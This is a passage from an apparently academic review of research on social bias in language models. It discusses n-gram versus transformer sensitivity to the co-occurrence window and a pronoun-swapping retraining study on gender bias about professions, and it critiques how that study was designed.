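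*From n-gram to Attention* (2025) adds a reason to expect such differences. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, so it closely resembles a co-occurrence table. The paper reports that bias in these models depends heavily on the size of their context window, while transformers, the design behind current language models, are much less sensitive to it. An analyst therefore has to test which co-occurrence window best predicts a transformer's behaviour and cannot just copy the model's own context length. The study also added controlled amounts of bias to training data and found that models amplified some kinds, such as bias about sexual orientation, more than others.

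All these comparisons are correlations, and a corpus that links nurses with "she" also contains many subtler cues about nursing. A more direct test is to change the counts and retrain the model. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this for professions on which a model shows gender bias. The researchers take training documents that mention these professions and swap the pronouns that fit the stereotype for those that do not. They then retrain the model three times and measure how its accuracy changes on sentences that follow or contradict the stereotype.

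Their rule swaps pronouns in any document that also mentions the profession, so it changes pronouns that refer to other people too. If the swap affected the model, that would show that the pronouns matter, but not whether those that refer to the professional matter more than the rest. Repeating the experiment with only the pronouns that readers link to the professional would test this. It would also show whether the co-occurrences that make a count disagree with readers make it worse at predicting model behavior.
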